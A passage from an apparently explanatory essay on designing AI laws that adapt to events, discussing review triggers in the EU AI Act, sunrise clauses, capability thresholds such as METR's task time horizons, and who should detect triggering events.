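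Developers could use the same route to ask for the one-week test, but the authority would have less reason to hurry. A wrong refusal would delay each release by 53 days, whereas approving a bad automated tester could put an attack tool into public use. A normal comment period would be reasonable for their requests.

### Choosing the events

*The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, by Amsterdam law professor Thibault Schrepel in the Network Law Review, scores eight EU digital laws on fourteen features that help a law adapt. The AI Act already has event triggers, since it lists technological breakthroughs and new risks as grounds for revision. But the Commission may propose changes and doesn't have to, and nobody else can start the process. Schrepel wants national authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups to have a formal power to trigger a review when a set threshold is met.

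Schrepel's criticism of the word "may" is fair, but the article is wrong that the European Commission can only add high-risk uses, since its power to remove them appears in the Commission's own review. The scores are based on the text of the laws, so they don't show whether a law with better triggers adapts faster. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, which gives its top grade for such triggers, also assesses policies as written and not their results.

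Some proposals would skip the review and let the event change the law directly. An article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*'s JOLT Digest proposes that legislators pass rules now that would apply only if AI has particular effects. The Institute for Law & AI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* suggests that some duties should start only once AI tools can automate compliance with them. Both are forms of what Ranchordás calls a sunrise clause, which gives companies time to prepare for a rule before it applies.

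A law written to respond to a specified future event would have almost no delay, but its authors must describe that event correctly. EU legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models while they were still negotiating the AI Act. The timing was lucky, since a few years later the same change would have needed a new law.

A trigger can also go out of date. A law might have required a review whenever a model could complete tasks that take an expert 20 hours. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, because its test set has too few long tasks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a definition that adjusts automatically, covering systems no more than a year behind the best on general benchmarks.

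A moving definition stops covering a dangerous model once better ones appear, even though the model is no safer than before. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that its definition also misses systems that perform poorly in general but are dangerous in one field, and suggests adding separate thresholds for particular risks. In the invented law, a cyberattack test that applies to models of any size would catch such systems better than a general benchmark.

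Someone also has to notice the event. The developer usually knows first but has the most to lose from reporting it, and the broken notice periods suggest that voluntary promises won't be enough. Independent testers can't cover everything either. METR's page lists recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI that it hadn't measured. A standing body like the transport safety board, with its own investigators and a legal right to examine systems, would be better able to notice, but it would need a budget before the first incident.

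Scheduled reviews would still be useful because a trigger responds only to what its authors thought to measure, so it can't prompt a change in the measure itself. The EPA replaced its measure after reviews found that smaller particles were the most harmful. An AI duty triggered by training compute will probably need a new measure too.
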